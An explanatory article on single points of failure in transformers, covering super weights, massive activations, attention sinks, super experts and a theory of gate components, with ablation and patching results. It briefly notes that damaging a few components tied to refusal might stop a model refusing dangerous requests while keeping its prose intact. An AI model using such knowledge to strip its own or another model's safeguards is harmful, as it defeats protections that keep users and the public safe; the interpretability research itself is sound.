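# Single points of failure in large neural networks: how a small component can control a model's behaviour, and how to find it

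## What it means for one small part to control a network

Llama-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion adjustable numbers, called weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one particular weight to zero. The model then produced "complete gibberish", according to Apple's summary of the work, *The “Super Weight”*.

Engineers call such a part a single point of failure. TechTarget's *single point of failure (SPOF)*, a reference entry on computing systems, defines the term as one fault that can stop an entire system, and gives the example of an application that runs on a single server. The usual remedy is redundancy. For example, Computer Hope's *Single point of failure* describes disk arrays that keep working after one disk fails.

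The term "single point of failure" fits neural networks a little loosely. Nobody designed that weight in Llama-7B to be indispensable; it became so during training. A failure can also affect one behaviour rather than the whole output. For example, if a few components influence whether a model refuses dangerous requests, damaging them might stop it from refusing while it still writes good prose. The subject therefore includes both components that nearly all output depends on and components that select one behaviour. Researchers have much stronger evidence for the first kind.

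### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the version in Meta's Llama family, which has strongly influenced other openly available models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that typically runs to thousands of entries, or channels. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks in all. No block replaces the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result:

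hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(norm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the vector before block i, Fᵢ is the block's computation, and "norm" rescales the vector to a standard length. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Because every block only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of the blocks' outputs.

An attention block contains several attention heads. At each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to add a weighted mixture of information from those positions. In effect, it copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. The residual stream is therefore the only channel through which components in different layers and positions communicate, as *Where Is Uncertainty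 Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. After the last block, one more matrix converts the final vector into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can change on its own: a weight, a neuron, a head, a whole feed-forward block, or a direction in the space of possible vectors. In the sum above, every component affects the output by two routes. Its contribution stays in the residual stream and reaches the final matrix directly. That contribution also changes the input to later components, and so changes what they add. A component can have almost no effect by the direct route and a very large one through later components, which is much of the reason such components are hard to find.

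Many recent models change the feed-forward block. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model as one that replaces the single block with several smaller ones, called experts, and uses a router to assign each token to a few of them. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and only the highest-scoring experts run. *What Gets Activated* (2026) gives two to six experts per token as an example.

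The router is much smaller than the experts it selects from. Take a hypothetical layer with 4,096 channels and 64 experts, each made of three matrices of 4,096 by 1,024. The experts have about 805 million weights between them, and the router has 4,096 × 64, or about 262,000. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) states more generally that a router's capacity is orders of magnitude smaller than that of its experts. The router is a gate that engineers deliberately build to determine which large computation runs. Most of the gates that interpretability researchers look for, if they exist at all, developed during training and are not marked on any diagram of the network.

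### Support components, gates and carriers

A fire alarm in an office building shows how a small part can control a larger system. The smoke detector is a cheap plastic disc that makes almost no noise, but its signal sets off the sirens, releases the fire doors and sends the lifts to the ground floor. The sirens make the noise but don't affect whether the alarm starts. The mains supply powers the alarm, but it also powers the lights, the lifts and everything else in the building.

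A *support component* in a network is like an alarm's mains supply, in that losing it degrades nearly all output. A *gate* is like the detector. Its state influences whether a particular downstream computation starts, however much or little it contributes directly to the output. A *carrier* is like the siren. It supplies much of the final signal for a behaviour but does not determine whether the behaviour starts.

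In a building's alarm system, the detector controls whether the sirens sound. Ranking the parts by how much noise they make would put the sirens first and the detector last. Cutting wires at random and recording how much of the building stops working would point to the mains supply. Both measurements are accurate, but neither identifies the detector. Researchers who study neural networks have the same problem, with billions of connections and no diagram of what each one does.

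The three roles can also overlap, because components in a network take numerical values rather than being simply on or off. Even the router combines roles. Its scores select the experts and weight the selected experts' outputs, so it affects both whether a computation runs and how much its result contributes.

### Four tests for a gate

A component has a good claim to be a gate if it is small, necessary, sufficient and specific.

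*Small* means a small share of the network, though how that share is measured depends on the component. One weight in Llama-7B is one part in seven billion. A single attention head in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, accounts for roughly 0.2% of the model's weights. A direction in activation space has no weights of its own. It is small only in that it is one dimension among hundreds or thousands, and many components may write to it.

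*Necessity* is how much of a behaviour disappears when the component's normal activation does. Researchers measure it by ablation: they replace the component's contribution with zero, with an average, or with its value on some other input. *Sufficiency* is how much of the behaviour appears when they insert the component's activation, recorded on an input that produces the behaviour, into a run on an input that does not (a technique known as activation patching). If "on" and "off" stand for the rates of the behaviour on the two sorts of input, one simple way to put both on a common scale is:

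necessity = (on − ablated) / (on − off)

sufficiency = (patched − off) / (on − off)

Suppose a model answers in French 95% of the time when the prompt calls for it and 5% of the time otherwise, a gap of 90 points. Ablating a certain head lowers the first figure to 50%, so the head's necessity is 45/90, or 0.5. Inserting the head's French-prompt activation into ordinary runs raises the second figure to 23%, so its sufficiency is 18/90, or 0.2. There is no agreed score at which a component becomes "necessary". A necessity of 0.5 is high for a single head, but half of the gap remains when the head is ablated.

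*Specificity* is the degree to which the intervention changes the behaviour in question and leaves other behaviour intact. A common check is to measure perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. If ablating the head also sharply raises perplexity on ordinary English, the result is weak evidence that the head has a specific role in French.

A component can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the parts of a fire alarm do. The mains supply is necessary for the alarm but not at all specific to it. If a room has two smoke detectors, either is sufficient to trigger the alarm, but neither is necessary because the other still works. Some systems reduce false alarms by sounding only when two detectors both sense smoke, which makes each detector necessary but not sufficient. Networks can contain all of these arrangements, and ablating one component at a time will miss pairs that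 back each other up.

A less obvious case is a building with only one siren. Removing the siren silences the alarm, and connecting it to a battery makes it sound without any smoke. The siren is also small and doesn't affect the lights. An investigator who measures only noise would therefore find it both necessary and sufficient. But when the battery sets off the siren, the fire doors stay open and the lifts keep running. To tell a gate from a lone carrier, a researcher has to check whether the other downstream parts respond, as well as the final output.

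A weight that is critical to running a model is also not necessarily important for retraining it. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) trained only the weights they had identified as critical in two models and froze the rest. Accuracy on a four-choice test fell to the level of guessing.

### The expectation of graceful degradation

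Researchers long expected that networks would generally not have parts like these. In the 1980s, connectionists modelled the mind with networks of simple units, and they saw resistance to damage as one of the attractions of this approach. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, the opening chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), gives the classic statement of this property. It uses the term graceful degradation, which means that performance declines gradually as damage mounts.

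In one of their examples, four units represent the sight of a rose and four represent its smell, and each unit takes the value +1 or −1. Every sight unit connects to every smell unit with a weight of +0.25 or −0.25, with the sign chosen so that the sight pattern reproduces the smell pattern. Each smell unit therefore receives four contributions of size 0.25, all with the correct sign, which add up to its correct value. Deleting one sight unit leaves every smell unit with the correct sign at 0.75 of its original strength, and deleting a second leaves the signs correct at half strength. With a thousand sight units instead of four, deleting any one would remove a thousandth of the signal.

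The argument is sound, but it depends on the knowledge being spread roughly evenly over the connections. The same chapter describes a network where it isn't, which stores facts about the members of two fictional gangs. Each person has one unit, and a man's name connects to his age and occupation only through that unit. Deleting the unit for a burglar called Lance stops the network from retrieving these facts from his name, but it can still do so for everyone else. McClelland and colleagues treat this as a special case and focus on distributed models. They also had random damage in mind, which is a much milder test than searching for the most damaging cut. Experiments were needed to show whether a network trained on real text would be more like the rose example or the gang network.

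### Two early results from transformers

The first results seemed to support graceful degradation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from two trained models by multiplying the heads' outputs by zero. One model translated English into French. The other was BERT, which learns by filling in blanked-out words and which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the translation model's encoder, the half that processes the English sentence, they removed each of the 96 heads in turn. Only 8 removals made a statistically significant difference, and half of those improved the translations. At the threshold they used, about one significant result would be expected by chance. Removing a single head lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by at most 0.53 points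 from 36.05.

They then cut whole layers down to their single best head. This hardly affected performance for most layers, but the translation model lost more than 13 BLEU points when they did it to the last layer of the attention that links the French output to the English input. Finally, they estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the model's error was to it, and removed heads from across the whole model, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered, and it fell sharply when they removed more.

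These experiments establish that most heads are redundant given all the others, but not whether some head controls an uncommon behaviour. Michel and colleagues scored overall performance on a test set, and removing a head that controls a behaviour found in one sentence out of a hundred would barely change the average. They also found that unequal importance developed during training in a smaller translation model. Heads mattered about equally in the first couple of passes over the data, but by the tenth pass unimportant heads had become common, and pruning up to 40% of all heads left at least 85% of the original score.

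Two years later, in *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found parts that BERT-type models could not function without. Each layer of BERT ends with a normalisation step that multiplies every channel by one learned weight and adds another. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for channels where both weights were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. Two of the 768 channels in BERT-base, the standard version, met these criteria. Setting both weights to zero for those two channels in all 12 layers changes 48 numbers. The table gives the cross-entropy loss (lower is better) for predicting blanked-out words in BERT-base and in RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The figures for random channels are averages over 1,000 draws.

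| Model | Intact | Random channels zeroed | Outlier channels zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so in BERT-base it rose from about 10 to about 93. The result is convincing because disabling two random channels barely affects the model, as a connectionist of the 1980s would have predicted, while disabling two chosen for their extreme weights severely damages it.

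The count of 48 weights makes the change sound somewhat smaller than it is. Zeroing them silences two channels at every token position in every layer's output. That is a bigger change than altering 48 weights picked from anywhere in the network, though it still silences only two of the 768 channels.

On the other tests, the outlier channels look like support components. Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT-base for nine language-understanding evaluations and then disabled both channels, which lowered all nine scores by between 8.6 and 44.1 points. Disabling one of the channels lowered the score most on a test of sentence similarity (23.4 points) and very little on a test of grammatical acceptability (2.2), while the other channel showed the reverse pattern. But neither channel comes close to selecting a single behaviour.

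They also tried the reverse order, disabling the channels before training for each evaluation, and the loss was never more than 2.9 points. Apparently the rest of the network can compensate for the missing channels if it is trained after they are disabled, so the channels are necessary to a particular trained model but not to the architecture. The architecture doesn't determine their position either, since two published copies of BERT-base with identical architectures have their outliers in different channels.

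## Theory: how training can give a small part large effects

A small part can gain as much influence as the outlier channels in BERT in two ways, both of which can be described with simple arithmetic. It can switch on larger parts, or a feed-forward block can in effect square the small part's signal, turning a moderately large input into an enormous output.

### A gate for answering in French

Suppose a network answers French prompts in French. Its French score measures how much its logits favour French words over English ones, and is 0 on an ordinary English prompt. On a French prompt, an early attention head (the gate) adds 0.05 directly to the score and switches on three later heads, which add 1.5 each. The total is 0.05 + 3 × 1.5 = 4.55.

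Direct logit attribution, a common way to rank components, measures what each component's own output adds to the final score, excluding any effect through later layers. Here it attributes 33% of the score to each of the three later heads and 0.05/4.55, or 1.1%, to the gate. But ablating the gate removes all 4.55, because without it the three heads never switch on.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the model's error through all routes combined, direct and indirect. If the three heads respond in proportion to the gate, a small change in the gate's output moves the French score 91 times as far as it would through the direct route alone (4.55/0.05). So once later heads depend on a gate, training can change the behaviour by adjusting the gate slightly. This doesn't explain why the heads came to depend on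 a single gate.

We now add a backup gate, which can also switch on the three heads but writes nothing to the French score. Both gates are active on French prompts, and either one is enough to switch on the heads.

| Intervention | French score, one gate | French score, gate and backup |
|---|---|---|
| None, French prompt | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Ablate one of the three later heads | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Ablate the gate | 0 | 4.50 |
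| Ablate both gates | n/a | 0 |
| Insert the gate's French activation on an English prompt | 4.55 | 4.55 |

The backup lowers the first gate's necessity from 1 to 0.011 but leaves its sufficiency at 1. The backup is even harder to find. Its attribution is zero and ablating it alone changes nothing, so it looks unrelated to French on both measures. To find it, a researcher would have to insert its activation on an English prompt, which gives 4.50, or ablate both gates at once. Real models also make up for missing components, which researchers call self-repair.

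### Deriving a massive activation

A single feed-forward block can produce a very large effect without switching on other components. In many language models, a few channels of the residual stream reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal, usually at the first token or at a delimiter such as a full stop. Researchers call these values massive activations, or spikes. Sun and colleagues derive how they arise in Llama 2 7B.

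The feed-forward block in a Llama model takes a normalised vector h and multiplies it by two matrices, A and B. It passes the first result through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and applies a third matrix, C:

y = C [SiLU(Ah) × (Bh)]

SiLU(x) is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to x when x is large and positive and close to 0 when x is large and negative. Sun and colleagues found that for spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so they drop it. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th rows of A and B, output channel k is then:

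yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Cₖᵢ (aᵢ · h)(bᵢ · h)

Every term multiplies two linear functions of the same input. The output is therefore a quadratic form, and doubling h would quadruple it. Any quadratic form can also be written as a sum of squares along perpendicular directions:

yₖ ≈ Σⱼ λⱼ (sⱼ · h)²

The directions sⱼ are unit eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λⱼ is the gain along its direction. No eigenvalue stands out for an ordinary channel in Llama 2 7B, but a spike channel has one that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term λ(s · h)² is a good approximation.

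Sun and colleagues trace the large eigenvalue to a few abnormally large entries in matrix C for spike channels, and to the matching rows of A and B, which are nearly parallel. Because the rows are nearly parallel, the product of their responses is close to a perfect square. If the rows were perpendicular, the product would have two eigenvalues of opposite sign, each half as large. The large entries in C are the kind of weight that Yu and colleagues call a super weight.

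The last step uses the normalisation. Before the block, the model rescales h to length √d, where d is the number of channels. If θ is the angle between h and the spike direction s, then s · h = √d cos θ, and:

yₖ ≈ λ d cos²θ

The paper prints this line as λ√d cos θ, but it should be λd cos²θ, because the line before it squares s · h, which equals √d cos θ. The surrounding text also describes a squared projection, so the argument still holds, but the correction greatly changes the size of the effect. In Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 channels, an input exactly along the spike direction produces 4,096λ, whereas the printed formula would give 64λ. An input with a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024λ, and one with a cosine of 0.1 gives about 41λ. For an input in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output averages λ.

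All the spike channels in Llama 2 7B have nearly the same spike direction, so they spike together, and their eigenvalues fix the ratios between the spikes. The first token reliably points in this direction because it can attend only to itself. Each early attention block therefore applies a fixed linear map to it whatever the prompt, and these maps steer it towards the spike direction. When Sun and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary in first position, 31,887 produced a spike. A full stop or a newline can also produce a spike later in the text because early heads at that position attend mostly to the token itself.

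### One layer and one channel

The derivation depends on being able to ignore SiLU. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families and found that this assumption roughly held in only one. They propose instead that a single channel of the block's input determines whether a spike appears.

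In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the spike comes from the feed-forward block in the second layer. On a sequence of five random tokens, channel 894 of that block's input was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. No other channel at the first token reached 2. The block's output at the first token can reach about 400.

To test whether channel 894 was responsible, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors. The output spiked when they swapped the largest value in a vector into channel 894, but not when they swapped it into channel 0 or channel 1742. Drawing the random values from distributions with more extreme maxima raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400. This is good evidence that a large value in channel 894 is enough to cause a spike within that block, and that the effect is fairly specific to that channel. The channel is a gate by the definition used here,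 although it triggers a spike rather than a behaviour such as answering in French.

They also prove that when one input channel has a very large value x, the output of this type of block approaches x² times a fixed vector. This is still a quadratic law, but SiLU now matters because it shuts off every intermediate unit whose weight on the channel has the wrong sign and leaves the others nearly unchanged. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the 8,192 intermediate units accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients that remain. So the description of the block as a quadratic amplifier with one preferred direction seems more accurate than the specific approximation Sun and colleagues used to reach it. The new version also removes the old one's incorrect prediction of a spike when the input points in exactly the opposite direction.

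Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace the spike more coarsely, to a single layer they call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B, they separately removed this layer's feed-forward block and the normalisation just before it. Without the feed-forward block, the first token's values still rose in the middle layers but then faded. Without the normalisation, the spike lasted through the network but was much smaller. They conclude that the two produce the spike jointly, with the feed-forward block generating and sustaining it and the normalisation setting its scale.

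This account is largely compatible with the quadratic one. Sun and colleagues fold the normalisation's learned weights into the matrices A and B for convenience, so λ already includes the large normalisation weights that Shi and colleagues measured. The locations also agree. Shi and colleagues identify layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B. Sun and colleagues, who count two blocks per layer, find that the spike enters Qwen3-8B at block 14, the feed-forward block of layer 7, and Qwen2.5-7B at blocks 8 and 10, which belong to layers 4 and 5. "A single layer" is therefore a slight simplification for Qwen2.5-7B. Shi and colleagues also saw a rise even without the feed-forward block, which suggests that other layers contribute something.

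### From a spike to a stored parameter

Once a block adds a spike to the residual stream, the spike stays there until another block cancels it. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 adds the spike, and block 62 cancels it by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically change the spike channels by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike.

Normalisation then gives tokens with this large value nearly the same vector. Suppose a first token has ordinary values of about 1 in most of its 4,096 channels, and spikes of 1,000 and 500 in two of them. Its vector has a length of about 1,120. Rescaling the vector to length 64 turns the spikes into about 57 and 29, and shrinks every ordinary value to about 0.06. A different first token would have different ordinary values but spikes in almost the same ratio. Even if the ordinary values of the two tokens were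 unrelated, the cosine between their normalised vectors would be about 0.997, so almost everything that distinguished the tokens would be lost. Sun and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 2 7B, where the cosines between spike tokens approach 1 after the spike appears.

Later attention heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from the first token for every prompt. A head weights each earlier token by a relevance score, which it computes by comparing the current token's query vector with the earlier token's key vector. Since the first token's key barely changes, its score depends almost entirely on the query, as it would if the key were a set of weights saved in the model. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as implicit parameters, which the network recomputes on every run instead of storing.

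Heads appear to use this fixed vector as a default. A head has to attend to something, because its attention proportions sum to one. In many heads, ordinary queries match the spike token's key better than other keys, and most of the attention goes to the first token, whatever it means. Such a token is called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues also trained models with other kinds of normalisation. These models had much smaller spikes but kept their sinks, so the spike is a convenient way to build a sink but not the only one.

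A crude test by Shi and colleagues supports the idea that the model relies on the constant vector. They zeroed the largest channels of the first token's input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 49.2% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, and from 86.7% to 29.1% on ARC-C, a science test with mostly four-choice questions. Both scores are close to what guessing would give. But they zeroed at least a tenth of all channels, many more than the few that spike, and zeroing a similar share at random also lowered the scores, to 56.0% and 57.5%.

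To explain why later blocks don't cancel the spike sooner, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which the Eye Fears* that these blocks keep adding to the spike channels but respond to them only weakly. They call this weak response read-blindness. They scored each channel from 0 to 1 for how weakly a given matrix responds to it, with 0.5 for an average channel. In three Llama-type models and one Qwen model, nearly every spike channel scored higher than nearly every other channel on the matrices that produce queries and values, and on the input matrices of the feed-forward blocks. The effect was much weaker for the matrices that produce keys, which fits the account of sinks, in which keys must respond to the spike.

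On the value matrices, the median spike channel scored between 0.70 and 0.78 in the layer where it scored highest. By the score's formula, its squared weights in that layer were still 28% to 43% of an average channel's, so "blindness" is too strong a word.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined saved copies of a model from different stages of training to see how spikes develop. The weak response to the spike channels appeared before the feed-forward amplifier, contrary to their expectation. A plausible explanation is that when later blocks hardly respond to a channel, growth in that channel barely affects the model's error, so training puts little pressure on it to stay small. The researchers also trained models in which either the value matrices or the input matrices of the feed-forward blocks could not become unresponsive to any channel. The spikes persisted, and the weak response developed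 in other matrices, so it seems unlikely that any one matrix is the root cause.

### The theory of conditional collapse

Unlike spikes, which affect almost all of a model's output, gates control individual behaviours. A theory of gates has to account for conditional rules, such as answering in French if the prompt calls for it. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) asks when removing a few components would make a network follow one branch of such a rule on every input.

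He tests the theory on small transformers with a lookup task. The input lists three keys with their values, followed by a marker and one more symbol. The rule for finding the right key has two branches. If the marker is "plain", the symbol is the key to look up. If it is "coded", the symbol stands for a different key according to a fixed code, and the network has to decode it first.

The theory makes four assumptions:

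- Each component adds its own contribution to the residual stream, in a fixed direction and with a strength that depends on the input.
- These contributions occupy only a few directions. (The proofs don't use this one.)
- Removing some components leaves everything else unchanged.
- The network chooses a branch by the sign of a score that is linear in the final vector.

Suppose a plain input and a coded input have the same correct answer, but the plain one scores +5 and the coded one −3. A positive score means "face value" and a negative score means "decode". The first theorem gives the exact conditions under which removing a set of components moves both scores to their midpoint, +1. The removed components must have made equal and opposite contributions to the two scores, and whatever remains must contribute equally to both. For example, if the removed components contributed +4 to the plain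 input's score and −4 to the coded one's, both inputs now score +1. The network then takes both symbols at face value, so it is right about the plain input and wrong about the coded one. Khemais calls this a conditional collapse. The error is systematic because the network still looks up values competently but no longer uses the marker.

A lopsided removal can reverse the result. If the components had contributed +6 and −2, both inputs would score −1 and the network would decode everything. Exact equality never occurs in a trained network, so Khemais also proves a version with tolerances. The collapse still goes in the midpoint's direction if the midpoint is further from zero than the lopsidedness plus half the remaining difference between the inputs.

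He trained five networks, each with 20 candidate components (16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks). He used activation patching to find the components that moved the answer from one branch to the other. He then deleted a few directions from those components' weights, trying two or three combinations per network. The table gives the highest rate at which any combination produced each of the two systematic errors. The intact networks he checked made neither error.

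| Network | Decodes plain inputs | Takes coded inputs at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 2 | 86% | 1% |
| Seed 11 | 41% | 47% |
| Seed 22 | 49% | 27% |
| Seed 33 | 87% | 20% |
| Seed 44 | 93% | 98% |

All five networks fit the theory's general picture, because each had at least two relevant components and the deleted parts covered no more than six directions in total. The evidence for collapse is more mixed. Khemais counts four networks as collapsing onto one rule but not the other, which is lenient for seeds 11 and 22, where neither error reached 50%. By a stricter count, three of the five collapsed almost completely.

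Only seed 44 collapsed in both directions. Deleting a single direction from one head made it decode nearly everything, while deleting directions from both that head and the feed-forward block in the same layer made it take nearly everything literally. Two removals that met the theorem's conditions must produce the same collapse, so at least one of these didn't meet them. Khemais's measurements suggest it was the larger removal, because its lopsidedness (6.3) exceeded the midpoint's distance from zero (4.2). The tolerance condition is safe but very conservative. Across 39 combinations of deletions, with 120 pairs of inputs each, it held only 10% of the time, although both inputs ended up on the predicted side 44.5% of the time.

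A second theorem explains how a model can show high sufficiency and low necessity without a backup gate. Inserting a component's activation changes the score by the difference between its contributions to the two inputs, whereas ablating it changes the score by its contribution to the current input alone. Suppose an input scores −1, and each of several components contributes −0.5 to it and +1 to its partner. Inserting any one component's activation from the partner raises the score to +0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating any one raises the score only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. The backup gate produced the same pattern, but here no component switches another on, so the pattern alone can't establish that a model has a backup gate. Khemais found something similar in another trained network, where inserting one feed-forward block's activation flipped 85% of answers but ablating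 the block left 57% of them correct.

The third assumption, that removing a component leaves everything else unchanged, is a problem for gates. Under this assumption, removing the French gate should have an effect of 0.05, but the actual effect is 4.55. The simple theory leaves out the interaction that makes the component a gate. Khemais derives a correction for one case, an attention head followed by the feed-forward block in its own layer. In his experiments, the larger the measured interaction, the worse the simple theory predicted the damaged network's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83 over the 39 combinations). He first saw a clean threshold between success and failure in 14 of the combinations, but withdrew the claim after the threshold did not hold in the other 25.

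### Whether a particular model has a gate

This theory cannot show that a given trained model contains a gate for a given behaviour. The French score of 4.55 could also come from 91 heads that each detect a French prompt independently and add 0.05. That network could give the same answers on every prompt as the one with a gate. Direct logit attribution would assign 1.1% of the score to each of the 91 heads, the same share it assigns to the gate in the other network. Only an intervention would distinguish the two networks, since ablating the gate would lower the score by 4.55, while ablating one of the independent heads would lower it by 0.05.

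The theory of spikes is more useful because it specifies which weights to inspect: abnormally large entries in one matrix and nearly parallel rows in two others. But it took measurements on six models to discover that one of its approximations usually fails. No comparable formula predicts from the weights whether training has produced a gate for a behaviour such as answering in French or refusing a dangerous request, or where that gate would be.

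## Removal experiments: weights, neurons and experts the whole model depends on

Yu and colleagues found the critical weight in Llama-7B by running the model on a single prompt. They examined the last of the three matrices in each feed-forward block, the one labelled C in the derivation above. Engineers call it the down-projection. In Llama-7B it turns 11,008 intermediate values into 4,096 output channels:

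yⱼ = Σₖ Cⱼₖ xₖ

Normally thousands of terms contribute to each output yⱼ. But if one intermediate value xₖ is far larger than the others and the weight Cⱼₖ is also unusually large, their product is much larger than the rest of the sum, so yⱼ ≈ Cⱼₖ xₖ. A spike then appears in both the matrix's input and its output.

To find this pair of spikes, Yu and colleagues recorded the largest value entering and leaving the down-projection in every layer. In Llama-7B, both values jumped in layer 2 (counting from zero). The input spike was in intermediate unit 7003 and the output spike was in channel 3968, so the weight that connects them is at row 3968, column 7003. They set that weight to zero and repeated the search until the largest spikes had mostly gone.

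Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they list, and usually no more than three. The one in Llama 2 7B is in the feed-forward block that adds the spike to the residual stream. They state that super weights are always in an early layer, but their list includes one in layer 24 of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B. Super weights in the same model also tend to share rows or columns. All four in OLMo-7B write to the same output channel, and the six in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini connect each of two intermediate units to the same three channels.

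Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left the coordinates unchanged in the two models mentioned, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat.

### The effect of removing one weight

Yu and colleagues tested Llama-7B on seven sets of questions without worked examples, and measured its perplexity on web text (C4) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2). As a control, they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

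| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy (%) | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11 | 7.08 | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14 | 763.65 | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22 | 7.57 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.09 | 476.23 | 720.57 |

Guessing would score about 29% on average, since four of the tests offer four choices, two offer two, and one asks for a missing word. If we use that score as the "off" value in the necessity formula, the super weight has a necessity of 0.84 and the 7,000 others together have 0.02. So a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

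The paper slightly overstates the damage. Its abstract describes a rise in perplexity of three orders of magnitude, but the actual increases are 108-fold and 214-fold, and accuracy stays somewhat above guessing on several tests. The damaged model is still useless for writing. On the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of full stops fivefold and commas tenfold.

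For the last row of the table, Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation at the layer where it normally first appears, to test how much of the weight's importance comes from that activation. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation explains only part of the weight's importance. The rest presumably comes from the weight's effect on other tokens, because it contributes to channel 3968 at every position.

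The true recovery may be smaller. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored scores equal the intact model's to two decimal places, while no other test recovered more than 43% of its lost score. If those two entries are copying errors, the recovery across the other five tests is about 31%. Restoring the spike undid only about a tenth of the damage to perplexity on either text, measured on the logarithmic scale researchers use for a model's loss.

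These results don't rule out other such weights in Llama-7B. The search can find only weights that produce spikes, the control covers only large weights, and nobody has tested all seven billion weights by removing them one at a time.

### Super experts

A mixture-of-experts model has a separate down-projection in every expert, but Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that this doesn't spread the risk. Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 128 experts in each of 48 layers, produce the massive activations.

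An expert counts as a super expert if it is in a layer where massive activations form and the largest output of its down-projection is both in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the largest such output in the model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, and the next was 63.5, so the exact cut-off hardly matters for that model.

To remove an expert, they skipped it whenever the router selected it. They compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from the whole model or from the same layers. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, and its random control uses experts chosen from the whole model.

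| Model | Super experts | Intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 |

Another control was to remove experts that have large outputs but aren't super experts. Three experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B produce extreme values, but too late in the model to create a massive activation that other layers can use. Removing them left perplexity at 8.71.

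Perplexity badly understates the damage to models that reason at length before answering, apparently because a small rise in error per token can ruin an answer thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity of 5.18 would not suggest a broken model, but its average score on five difficult science, mathematics and programming tests fell from 75.64 to 1.81. Qwen3-30B-A3B can answer with or without long reasoning. Removing the same three experts lowered its average from 70.22 to 55.00 on nine standard tests without long reasoning, and from 69.37 to 4.02 on harder tests with long reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, the damaged models usually repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

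The DeepSeek-R1 result needs more caution than the others. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. A random draw of ten from the 15,677 experts would almost never include a shared one, and Su and colleagues don't mention matching their controls for shared experts. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing five experts that are always in use. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral have no shared experts, so this doesn't affect their results.

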